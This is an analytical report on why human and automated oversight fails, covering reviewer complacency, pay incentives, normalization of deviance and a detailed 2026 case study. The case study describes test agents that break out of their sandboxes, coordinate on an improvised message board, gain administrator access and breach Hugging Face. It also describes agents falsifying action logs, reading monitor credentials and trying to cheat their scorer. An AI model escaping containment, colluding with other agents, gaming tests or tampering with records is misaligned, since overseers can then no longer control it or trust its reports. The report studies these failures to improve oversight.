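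The evidence is stronger for some parts of the loop than for others. Developers train models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. People clearly approve some faulty work. It is less certain that people get worse at supervising agents as they keep doing it, since the colonoscopy studies conflict and neither measured how well doctors caught the AI's mistakes. The last step, in which a system trained on weak approvals weakens its reviewers further, is conjecture. Nobody appears to have observed the whole loop, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential one.

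They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that may be changing as it runs. This difference might make adaptation harder, but it doesn't show that adaptation would fail. Developers could also break the loop by auditing approvals against an independent measure of quality before training on them.

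### Why rarer errors make checking costlier to motivate

Staying attentive also takes effort, and reviewers may reasonably ask what they get for it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this problem grows as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their "human-AI contracting paradox": when AI errors are rare, reviewers spend nearly all their effort confirming correct work, so it costs more to keep them vigilant.

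Suppose the insurer pays its reviewer a reward for each claim that turns out correct. Careful checking costs the reviewer a dollar's worth of effort per claim and catches 75% of the AI system's errors. A reviewer who simply approves everything catches none. Careful checking therefore pays only if

AI error rate × 75% × reward ≥ $1

The reward has to be about $67 per correct claim when the error rate is 2%, and about $667 when it falls to 0.2%. The insurer would pay the reward on nearly every claim, because nearly every claim is correct whether or not anybody checks it.

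Yin, Su and Li proved a more general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). Under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. This includes rules that use random spot checks or bonuses for a good overall record. For simple rewards like the insurer's, the pay needed grows at least in proportion to one divided by the error rate.

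One proposal is to plant errors on purpose and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they catch. If 5% of claims contain a planted error, a bonus of about $27 is enough to make careful checking worthwhile, because 5% × 75% × $27 is about $1. The incentive to check no longer depends on the AI system's own error rate. The average cost is about a dollar per claim, plus the cost of making the planted errors and removing any that reviewers miss. The scheme works only if reviewers can't recognise a planted error without doing the check.

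The proof assumes that pay can't be negative, so the insurer can't fine reviewers for missed errors, and that reviewers care only about money and effort. Professional pride and fear of liability may keep many people careful for much less pay. Yin and colleagues also modelled effort without measuring it in real reviewers. Still, they identify a weakness in paying reviewers for accurate results, which is that the pay mostly rewards them for the AI system's accuracy.

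Bastani and Cachon's analysis implies that a company might rationally delay a better AI system, choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, or drop human review and accept occasional failures. Dropping review is sensible for small insurance claims, but not where one missed error could be catastrophic. Wharton's summary also recommends systems with predictable weaknesses, so that people can concentrate on the cases where the AI is likely to fail.

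### Radiologists who found more cancers with AI

A Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women provides the strongest evidence against general pessimism about human reviewers. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual pair of radiologists without AI, without raising more false alarms. Interim results had shown that using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance.

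The workflow probably contributed to this success. The software scored each mammogram for risk, and the clinics sent high-risk images to two radiologists and most others to one. This concentrated human attention where cancer was more common, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. The radiologists could also compare the software's output directly with the image, whereas someone reviewing an agent's code or a long chain of its actions often has to work out what the right result would have been. Training and experience may matter too. In Norway, AI raised detection among less experienced doctors but not among experienced ones.

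The trial also measured something different from the studies of deskilling. It compared whole screening procedures and did not isolate the radiologists' ability to catch what the software missed. If the software alone flagged 70% of cancers and the radiologists accepted all of those findings, they would have to catch only 35% of the remaining cancers for the total to reach 80.5%. These figures are invented, but they show how a team can improve while its human members contribute less than they would alone. Patients may be well served by this arrangement as long as the software keeps working, but the quality of the human check would matter much more if the software began to miss more cancers.

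### What happened when researchers tested remedies

Many attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have failed. Becker and colleagues list several from earlier research, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Filming people improved their detection overall but did not reduce the effect. Studies in which two people search have produced conflicting results.

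Seeded cases, known faults added to the normal work, have done better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a T among L-like shapes, with a T in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback, either scattered through the task or grouped in the middle, increased detection of the real targets while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier test of grouped cases by Wolfe and colleagues also improved detection but produced more false alarms.

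However, the benefit was narrow. When the students had to look for both a T and an O, seeding helped more with whichever letter appeared more often in the seeded displays. Eye tracking showed that the students looked more at shapes resembling the seeded target but did not inspect more of each display. If an insurer plants only misread invoices, its reviewers may therefore get better at finding those but no better at finding a new type of fraud. Seeding may also add little where strong checks already exist. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

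Some experimental evidence supports rewarding rare finds. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets faster and more accurately than equal rewards did, although frequency still mattered more than reward. Better displays have been less successful. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The extra confidence could be harmful if it led them to stop checking sooner.

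Another option is to give people fewer cases. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy in their experiment was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people. Suppose the insurer sent its reviewer only the 1,000 most doubtful claims, and these contained 32 of the 40 errors that the checker missed. A reviewer who caught 75% of them would miss eight, and the eight errors in the unreviewed claims would bring the total missed to 16. Reviewing every claim would be better if the reviewer still caught 75%, since only ten errors would be missed. But if the extra work lowered the detection rate to 50%, 20 would be missed, and reviewing only the doubtful claims would be better. That policy would still leave the AI system's confident mistakes without any human check.

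Mitchell and colleagues also recommend requiring reviewers to record their own decision before they see the AI system's. This should keep the system's answer from influencing theirs, but they did not test it on people supervising agents. They cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so reviewers might look for ways around this step.

Their proposal to rotate people between assisted and unassisted work is also untested in that setting. The Norwegian results are mildly encouraging, since doctors performed about as well after a period with AI as before it. But the Polish doctors were already alternating between days with and without AI when their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused that fall, regular practice without AI did not prevent it.

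## Organisations that come to accept warning signs

An organisation can leave the cause of an error in place even after a reviewer reports the error. Suppose the insurer expects 10 wrong decisions a day to get past its checks, and an audit finds 30. Few customers have complained, so managers decide 30 is tolerable. When the next audit finds 40, they compare it with 30 and see an increase of a third, although 40 is four times what they originally expected.

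This is a monitoring gap because an alert led to no action. In the recursive model, the detection rate d counts only faults that somebody finds and removes, so a tolerated fault lowers it just as a missed one does. By accepting 30, the managers have also changed the standard for judging the next audit, which makes further inaction more likely.

### Incubation, normalization and drift

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, the sociologist Barry Turner (1976) used public inquiries into three disasters to study how organisations overlook warning signs for years. He described an "incubation" stage before each disaster, in which events that contradicted people's beliefs about a hazard accumulated unnoticed. Sometimes a more obvious problem distracted people from the dangerous one. People also dismissed complaints from outsiders, failed to follow regulations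 and played down the danger as it emerged. Incubation ends when an event, perhaps a minor one, sets off the disaster.

One of the three disasters happened at Aberfan in Wales in 1966, when a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and nearby houses and killed 144 people, most of them children. The heap stood above underground springs, and according to the University of Oxford, numerous warnings that it was unstable were ignored. Another company's heap, about five miles away, had slid in 1939, according to AGU (2016), a blog of the American Geophysical Union.

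Turner was mainly interested in warnings that people overlook or misunderstand. Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, wanted to explain how people can recognise an anomaly, discuss it openly and carry on. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she called this the normalization of deviance, in which people repeatedly depart from a safety standard without disaster and come to regard the departure as normal. People can do this without being reckless, and Vaughan concluded that the managers who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe.

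The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had documented damage on earlier flights to the O-rings, which sealed joints in the booster rockets. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts how each safe return seemed to confirm that the damage was acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers from the company that made the boosters warned that the seals could fail in the cold. By then the burden of proof had reversed, so the engineers had to show that launching was unsafe, and managers overruled them. The earlier safe flights were weak evidence that the damage was acceptable, because even if every launch had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would have been a 38% chance of completing all 24 safely.

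The safety researcher Sidney Dekker describes a slower process, called drift into failure, in which people may not notice any anomaly. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* uses the example of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000 and killed 88 people. A screw mechanism that adjusted the aircraft's tail had worn out for lack of grease. The manufacturer originally recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours, but the interval grew in steps. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the 300-hour figure.

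| Year | Greasing interval (flight hours) | Increase over previous interval | Multiple of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | 300 | – | 1.0 |
| 1985 | 700 | 133% | 2.3 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 20% | 4.0 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 33% | 5.3 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | 59% | 8.5 |

The airline also measured wear on the mechanism less often, raising the interval from 2,500 hours to about 9,550, so faster wear could go unnoticed for longer. At the last check, in 1997, the first measurement put the wear exactly at the permitted limit. A second measurement gave a better result, and the aircraft returned to service. Technicians did not have to record these measurements, so nobody could see a trend.

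Dekker's explanation is that organisations get much clearer feedback about savings than about safety. A longer interval saves money at once, while the added risk stays invisible until something breaks. Each interval that passes safely then becomes the starting point for the next extension.

The definition of a reportable problem also changes. Before 1985, going more than 2,500 hours without measuring the wear might have counted as an incident, but by 1996 the schedule allowed it. The longer interval therefore increased the danger and also removed a report that might have revealed it. Similarly, a software monitor can stop raising alerts when engineers keep updating its baseline.

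Dekker doubts that incident reports can do much more to prevent accidents in industries that are already very safe, because people don't report what they consider normal work. Barkett and colleagues, by contrast, recommend anonymous incident reporting for AI. It should help most when staff recognise an anomaly but managers don't act on it. It would do less about drift, unless somebody also compared current practice with the original standard.

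### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was walking a bicycle across the road (KPBS, 2019). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification alternated between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with every change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't correctly predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

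Uber had designed the system to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, because a false alarm could cause a violent manoeuvre. The operator received no alert during that second. If, after the delay, the hardest braking the system was allowed to use could not prevent the crash, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

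Preventing the crash therefore depended on the operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone. The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to avoid the collision.

| Safeguard | State at the time of the crash | What Uber relied on instead |
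|---|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking | Off whenever Uber's system was driving | Uber's system and the operator |
| Uber's emergency braking | Delayed by one second, then withheld because a crash was unavoidable | The operator |
| Second operator | Removed about five months earlier | The remaining operator, with a tablet for recording events |
| Review of video from inside the car | Rare, usually after somebody reported a possible violation | Operators following the phone rule and reporting colleagues who broke it |

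Each decision had a reason. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies, and the braking system could not prioritise one command over another if they conflicted. But Volvo's system might have saved Herzberg. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

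Uber removed the second operator from its test cars after a new tablet made it easier to record events. Having one operator per car let the company run more cars, but that operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Removing the second operator probably also weakened the video check, because supervisors rarely reviewed video without a report and there was no longer a colleague in the car to make one.

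Suppose each of four safeguards (Volvo's braking, Uber's braking and two operators) independently fails to prevent one dangerous encounter in ten. All four would then fail together once in 10,000 encounters. Removing any one would raise this to once in 1,000, which a manager might accept because three remain. Removing three would raise it to once in ten. The danger of each removal therefore depends on what other people have already removed, as Rasmussen argued about shortcuts.

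Uber had seen signs of trouble. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use, retrained nine and dismissed nine, but it did not regularly review videos of its operators. Investigators found no evidence that it had ever reviewed this operator's videos. Uber also trained operators to deal with people crossing away from crosswalks, which they routinely encountered, but its software had no provision for such pedestrians.

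Uber's test trips before the autumn of 2017 had a second operator on board, so they were weak evidence of the risk with only one. Even so, the company's record probably looked reassuring. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents across its test fleet, another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote separately that Uber had dropped the second operator partly because everything was going so well. That would fit Vaughan's theory, but Uber itself gave only the tablet and the larger number of test cars as reasons. Uber also switched off Volvo's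 braking for a technical reason, rather than letting it fall gradually out of use. The case is therefore better evidence that safeguards came to depend on one another than that Uber's standards slipped step by step.

After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on, removed the one-second delay and brought back the second operator. It also installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, although its test cars were by then limited to 25 miles per hour instead of 45.

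### Are AI laboratories drifting?

Barkett and colleagues argue that the companies building the most advanced AI systems show the same pattern, through four mechanisms. The first, production pressure, comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China, which makes safety work look like a delay. The second, false assurance from success, arises when developers treat good test scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety. The third is structural secrecy, in which the ordinary division of labour keeps safety researchers' findings from the people who decide on releases. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight, which they attribute to companies writing the safety policies that are supposed to constrain them and running the tests themselves. Their evidence includes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, in which OpenAI also discounted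 alerts.

The historical argument is based on the Challenger and Three Mile Island accidents and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. Barkett and colleagues chose these cases because investigators had documented them unusually well, and they acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms work, "not how often they end in failure". They do not measure the rate of drift at AI companies or anywhere else. They also concede that AI companies are more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were, and that the resignations and policy changes they cite could be signs that organisations are learning under difficult conditions.

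They suggest studying successive versions of companies' safety policies to tell whether a company is learning or normalizing deviance. If it is learning, the changes should follow new safety findings, whereas changes that normalize deviance should follow competitors' actions and make the policies more permissive. This would be a useful test, but they leave it to future research.

AI companies also have few established standards to deviate from. NASA had mature procedures when it drifted, whereas Barkett and colleagues describe the governance of AI as "embryonic". Some companies may be setting inadequate standards from the start rather than abandoning good ones, and comparing current practice with the original standard would not reveal that problem.

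### Does tolerating anomalies cause disasters?

Disaster inquiries alone can't show whether tolerating warning signs makes disasters more likely, because they examine only systems that failed, as Perrow noted in a passage quoted in *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on Turner's work. Suppose 800 of 1,000 organisations tolerate some recurring anomaly, and 1% of organisations have a disaster whether or not they tolerate an anomaly. Eight of the ten inquiries will find a tolerated anomaly, even though tolerating it made no difference. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalization in all five industries it covered, from aviation to healthcare. We would expect that result if normalization is dangerous, but also if it is common everywhere.

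Hindsight makes the problem worse because an investigator knows which signal came before the disaster, while the people at the time had many others to consider. Turner warned against judging them too harshly for this reason. In the blog post *fallibility realised is not drift into failure*, Long (2025) complains that a study of a mining disaster took Dekker's idea as given and made the events fit it. Dekker's claim that all open systems are continually adrift adds to this worry, because a theory that applies to every organisation can't explain why only some fail.

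Evidence recorded before a disaster is less open to the criticism that it relies on hindsight. People could have checked Alaska Airlines' maintenance intervals, Uber's 18 phone violations and the engineers' objections to launching Challenger at the time. But such records can't show how many equally worrying signs, in the same organisations or elsewhere, were not followed by a disaster.

Research on high-reliability organisations covers hazardous operations with long safe records, so it provides some of the comparison that studies of disasters lack. Williams and Yampolskiy mention constant training, front-line authority, goals shared across the whole organisation, and limits on learning by trial and error. If such habits can hold back drift, drift is not inevitable. But these researchers chose cases because they were successes, and disaster researchers chose cases because they were failures,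 so neither group can say how much a particular habit lowers the risk.

The two bodies of research may describe different periods in an organisation's life. Scott Snook used the term "practical drift" for the slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure. Shortcuts can work well while groups operate fairly independently, then fail when an unusual event forces them to coordinate closely. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, as cited by Williams and Yampolskiy, high-reliability habits limit this drift and help staff manage the incidents that still occur, but these habits can weaken over time.

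No organisation can stop work for every anomaly, and many are harmless. A stronger test would record which anomalies each organisation tolerates, then track which organisations have serious accidents. Such accidents are rare, so the test would need many organisations and many years. In the meantime, the insurer could write down before the next audit how many wrong decisions would make it stop and investigate. It could also require new evidence of safety, beyond another quarter without a disaster, before anyone raised that number.

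## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026, gap by gap

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the problem three times in the seven weeks before the break-in. Nothing they did in May stopped it, in June they let the agents continue, and in early July they repaired the damage without addressing the behaviour that caused it.

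OpenAI described these events in a technical report on August 26. On the same day, the nonprofit evaluator METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a separate study, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no direct route to the internet or to other agents. But the agents needed to install software, so all the sandboxes could reach one shared package store. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous activity in its public products to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also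 offers to customers.

### Three warnings before the breach

On May 12, during a training run, an agent needed a file it could not reach. It left a note in the package store asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the store, partly by using information from the notes. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using these notes to communicate and also saw forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not explained what the team did next, but training continued with the channel open, and the agents kept communicating.

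On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the store. The next day a security monitor raised an alert about a scan of OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The monitor and the investigation both worked, but the alert led to no action. Two days later the agents ran their own code inside the store for the first time.

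The effect of stopping the evaluation is less clear. OpenAI wiped the store a week later, which removed whatever access the agents had gained in the meantime, and the July breach did not depend on that access. Stopping the evaluation might still have brought the deeper investigation forward. The decision to let it continue looks like normalization of deviance, although one judgement by on-call staff is not enough evidence that a standard was slipping.

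The agents' heavy traffic knocked out the store late on July 4. Responders investigating the outage found an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes the agents had used and brought up a clean copy. Evaluations resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why the communication mattered, although the responders on June 27 had already found the board. The repair therefore dealt with the compromised software but did not address the agents' tendency to look for ways out and to recruit one another. Less than 47 hours after the clean store came online, an agent used it to reach the internet again.

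| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What staff did | Days before the breach began |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Notes between agents and forbidden internet access | No explanation published | 46 |
| June 27 | Agents scanning the internal network | Found the source and let it continue | 14 |
| July 5 | Agents with administrator's rights over the package store | Rebuilt the store and resumed testing two days later | 6 |

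The same gap in understanding probably affected all three chances to stop the agents, so they were not independent. OpenAI says that novel behaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. If nobody had a category for the problem in May, the people who encountered it in July probably lacked one too.

### The breach and its discovery

Agents set up a new message board on July 8. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files there over the following days. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early on July 11, agents began extracting private information from Hugging Face's servers.

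About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Agents read on the board about the attack and switched to it, which is how a cascade spreads. But some of the activity had a shared cause instead, because many agents had tasks they could not solve and looked for help in the same place. We therefore can't work out from the number of participants how many others each one drew in.

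The agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. They also reached five customer datasets, according to a Hugging Face statement reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help, as KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported. Its monitoring had the advantage of not depending on what OpenAI's staff had come to regard as ordinary.

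Luck may have helped as well. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR suspects an outside process ended them but did not find out which one.

OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible when Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, an OpenAI security monitor raised an alert about unusual account activity on the company's own systems. Responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but it had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the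 OpenAI accidental attack*).

That conversation took place nine days after the breach began, and the delay could easily have been longer. The July 19 alert came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI says that activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If those agents had not attacked, OpenAI would have had no alert to investigate.

### Which failures led to further failures?

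Some safeguards that could have stopped the agents were missing. OpenAI had switched off its filters for the test. It already had a monitor that read models' written reasoning, but used it mainly on internal coding work and not on research. The package store did not keep one user's activity separate from another's. No earlier failure caused any of these weaknesses, so an ordinary event tree could represent them all. They also explain much of the breach, even without any feedback.

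Missed failures do, however, seem to have made later ones more likely. Some training runs rewarded misbehaviour. In one task, OpenAI told an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received full credit. OpenAI later searched the records of one run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents probed forbidden infrastructure more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

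This is what the recursive model's b would look like in a training run, since each misdeed the grader missed helped train the next version. But the rise could also have occurred because a more capable model finds more openings, even if nobody rewards it for using them. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to train the same model again without those rewards, and it has not reported doing so.

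The research model also trained during the weeks when the message board existed. Wiping the store on July 6 erased the notes, so the agents that built the new board could not have copied the old one. OpenAI thinks the training had made the idea more obvious to them, which is plausible. But the main board's origin, as METR reconstructs it, looks more like ordinary problem-solving. An agent discovered it could create entries in the store, took seven hours to conclude its task was impossible, and only then thought of using the entries to ask for help. METR also notes that other companies' agents have improvised message boards. OpenAI's training may therefore have made the behaviour more likely without being necessary for it.

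The clearest feedback came after the breach. On July 13, agents had stolen a key that let them create administrator credentials for OpenAI's package store, and nobody noticed. Six days later, agents running on a different model found key material and code that the earlier activity had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI identified the material and what the later agents did with it, so there is direct evidence for this link. The later agents then read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitor. OpenAI does not report that they disabled any sensor, but an intrusion of this kind could lower the chance of detecting the next one.

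The best evidence of a recursive cascade concerns OpenAI's own systems on July 19. Feedback through training is a reasonable but untested hypothesis for the attack on Hugging Face.

### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym also had a fault. OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of its 898 tasks. These were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

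Many of these tasks were probably impossible. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. The test kept running and returning scores anyway, a silent failure in the tool OpenAI was using to measure its models. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget had days to look for another way to pass. Agents also participated in the board more when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, so part of the effect may come from agents on hard tasks running for longer.

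The two investigations differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. According to the Redwood investigator Greenblatt (2026), the agents had a universal way to cheat within four hours. They did not trust it, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not included that check, but the agents spent days trying to get around it and broke into Hugging Face in the attempt.

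If METR is right, removing the impossible tasks would have been an easy way to lower the risk. Some risk would have remained, because some agents with solvable tasks also used the board.

### Would OpenAI's new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That timing is believable because more than 60 hours passed between the first message on the rebuilt store and the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers. The monitor could have taken a day and a half to react and still given more than a day's warning. It would also have had plenty to detect, since the agents openly discussed their plans in their written reasoning, including their attempts to deceive the scorer.

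But OpenAI gives no details of how it tested this, and it has had the chance to improve its methods on the same behaviour. It acknowledges that hindsight made its searches better at detecting what happened. A fairer test would use recordings the developers had not studied, including many from evaluations where nothing went wrong.

Those quiet evaluations matter because OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate either. METR says at least tens of thousands of agents were launched in July. If 20,000 agents all behaved properly and the monitor paged staff for 0.5% of them, there would be 100 false pages. At half an hour each, they would take 50 hours to work through, and staff might then be slower to believe the next page.

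To stop the attack, a page would also have had to make the responders act differently. On June 27 they already knew that agents were using a message board to move around the network, and they let them continue. The new monitor would have given them little more information. OpenAI's estimate therefore supports only the claim that it could have detected the activity in time. Whether it would have stopped the attack depends on its response rules.

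Future agents may also interfere with the monitor. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. A month later, the company published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

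### How far the two investigations can be trusted

OpenAI was describing its own failures under the threat of legal action, so its admissions, such as the one about the decision on June 27, are fairly credible, and its reassurances are less so. Outsiders can't check its figures on training, which come from searches of its own records. It is still reviewing how staff handled the early signals, so the reasons for the decisions in May and June remain largely unknown. But, as the newsletter Platformer pointed out, no rule required OpenAI to publish this much.

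METR and Redwood sent three people to OpenAI's offices for six days. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They could not query the research model. Their review covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from July 7 or later. They did not assess the missed warnings in May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the July 19 intrusion or the planned remedies. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR says that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

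The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They saw no sign that it lied, but doubted they would have noticed if it had. The investigators may therefore have overlooked some of the same things as the agents.

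Some of the records were false as well. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made the log of their actions differ from what they did. All the cases it found were small experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. Hugging Face's records and the message board also support the general course of events, but figures such as the 700 participants are better read as estimates.

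### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI promised tighter limits on network access, stronger isolation around high-risk agents and closer monitoring of its research systems. It aims to extend the reasoning monitor, which analyses sequences of activity as well as single actions (a form of trajectory-level monitoring), to every model that can use tools. OpenAI also plans to set thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run and to penalise misbehaviour during training. The penalties would address the feedback through rewards, provided the graders can recognise the misbehaviour.

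The most specific change is to how OpenAI responds to alerts. The reasoning monitor now pages staff at any hour about the most severe cases. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a circuit breaker that would end an evaluation if nobody answered the page.

This reverses the burden of proof that failed in June, when responders confirmed that the activity was real but saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a confirmed alert means a pause. The rule could save hours, judging by July 19, when responders took five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the evaluations. A pause after 30 minutes would have come more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

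However, OpenAI describes the rule only for pages from its reasoning monitor, and the alerts on June 27 and July 19 both came from a conventional security tool. The rule also leaves staff to decide what counts as a false alarm. If pauses often delay important research, staff may be under pressure to decide quickly.

### Criticism and California's lawsuit

State officials have taken a harsher view than either investigation. Alabama announced a subpoena on August 24 and accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). That overstates the case, because OpenAI's monitors raised alerts on June 27 and July 5, and the failure was mostly in how people handled those alerts. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded more transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney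 General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped, and of misleading the public about its safeguards. It also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report says its own alert came a day earlier. Both versions are partly right, because the alert revealed an intrusion at OpenAI but staff needed Hugging Face's information to confirm the connection.

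The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, Xinhua reports. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident.

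California says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also accuses the company of withholding details of the full set (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If many of these incidents came before July, they strengthen the argument that OpenAI should have expected another escape. They would also suggest that most escapes end well short of a breach like this one, since OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of its kind. Without the full list, nobody outside the company can work out what share of the incidents became serious or what stopped the rest.

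No ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026, and the state's allegations remain untested in court.

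## Why every check can pass while a system gets worse

OpenAI's monitors raised alerts in June and July 2026, and most of the problems came from how people handled them. A system can also get worse without triggering any alert, even when every monitor works as designed. The decline may stay below every alert threshold, be hidden by random variation or averaging, or lower the baseline it is measured against.

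### Losses too small to set off an alarm

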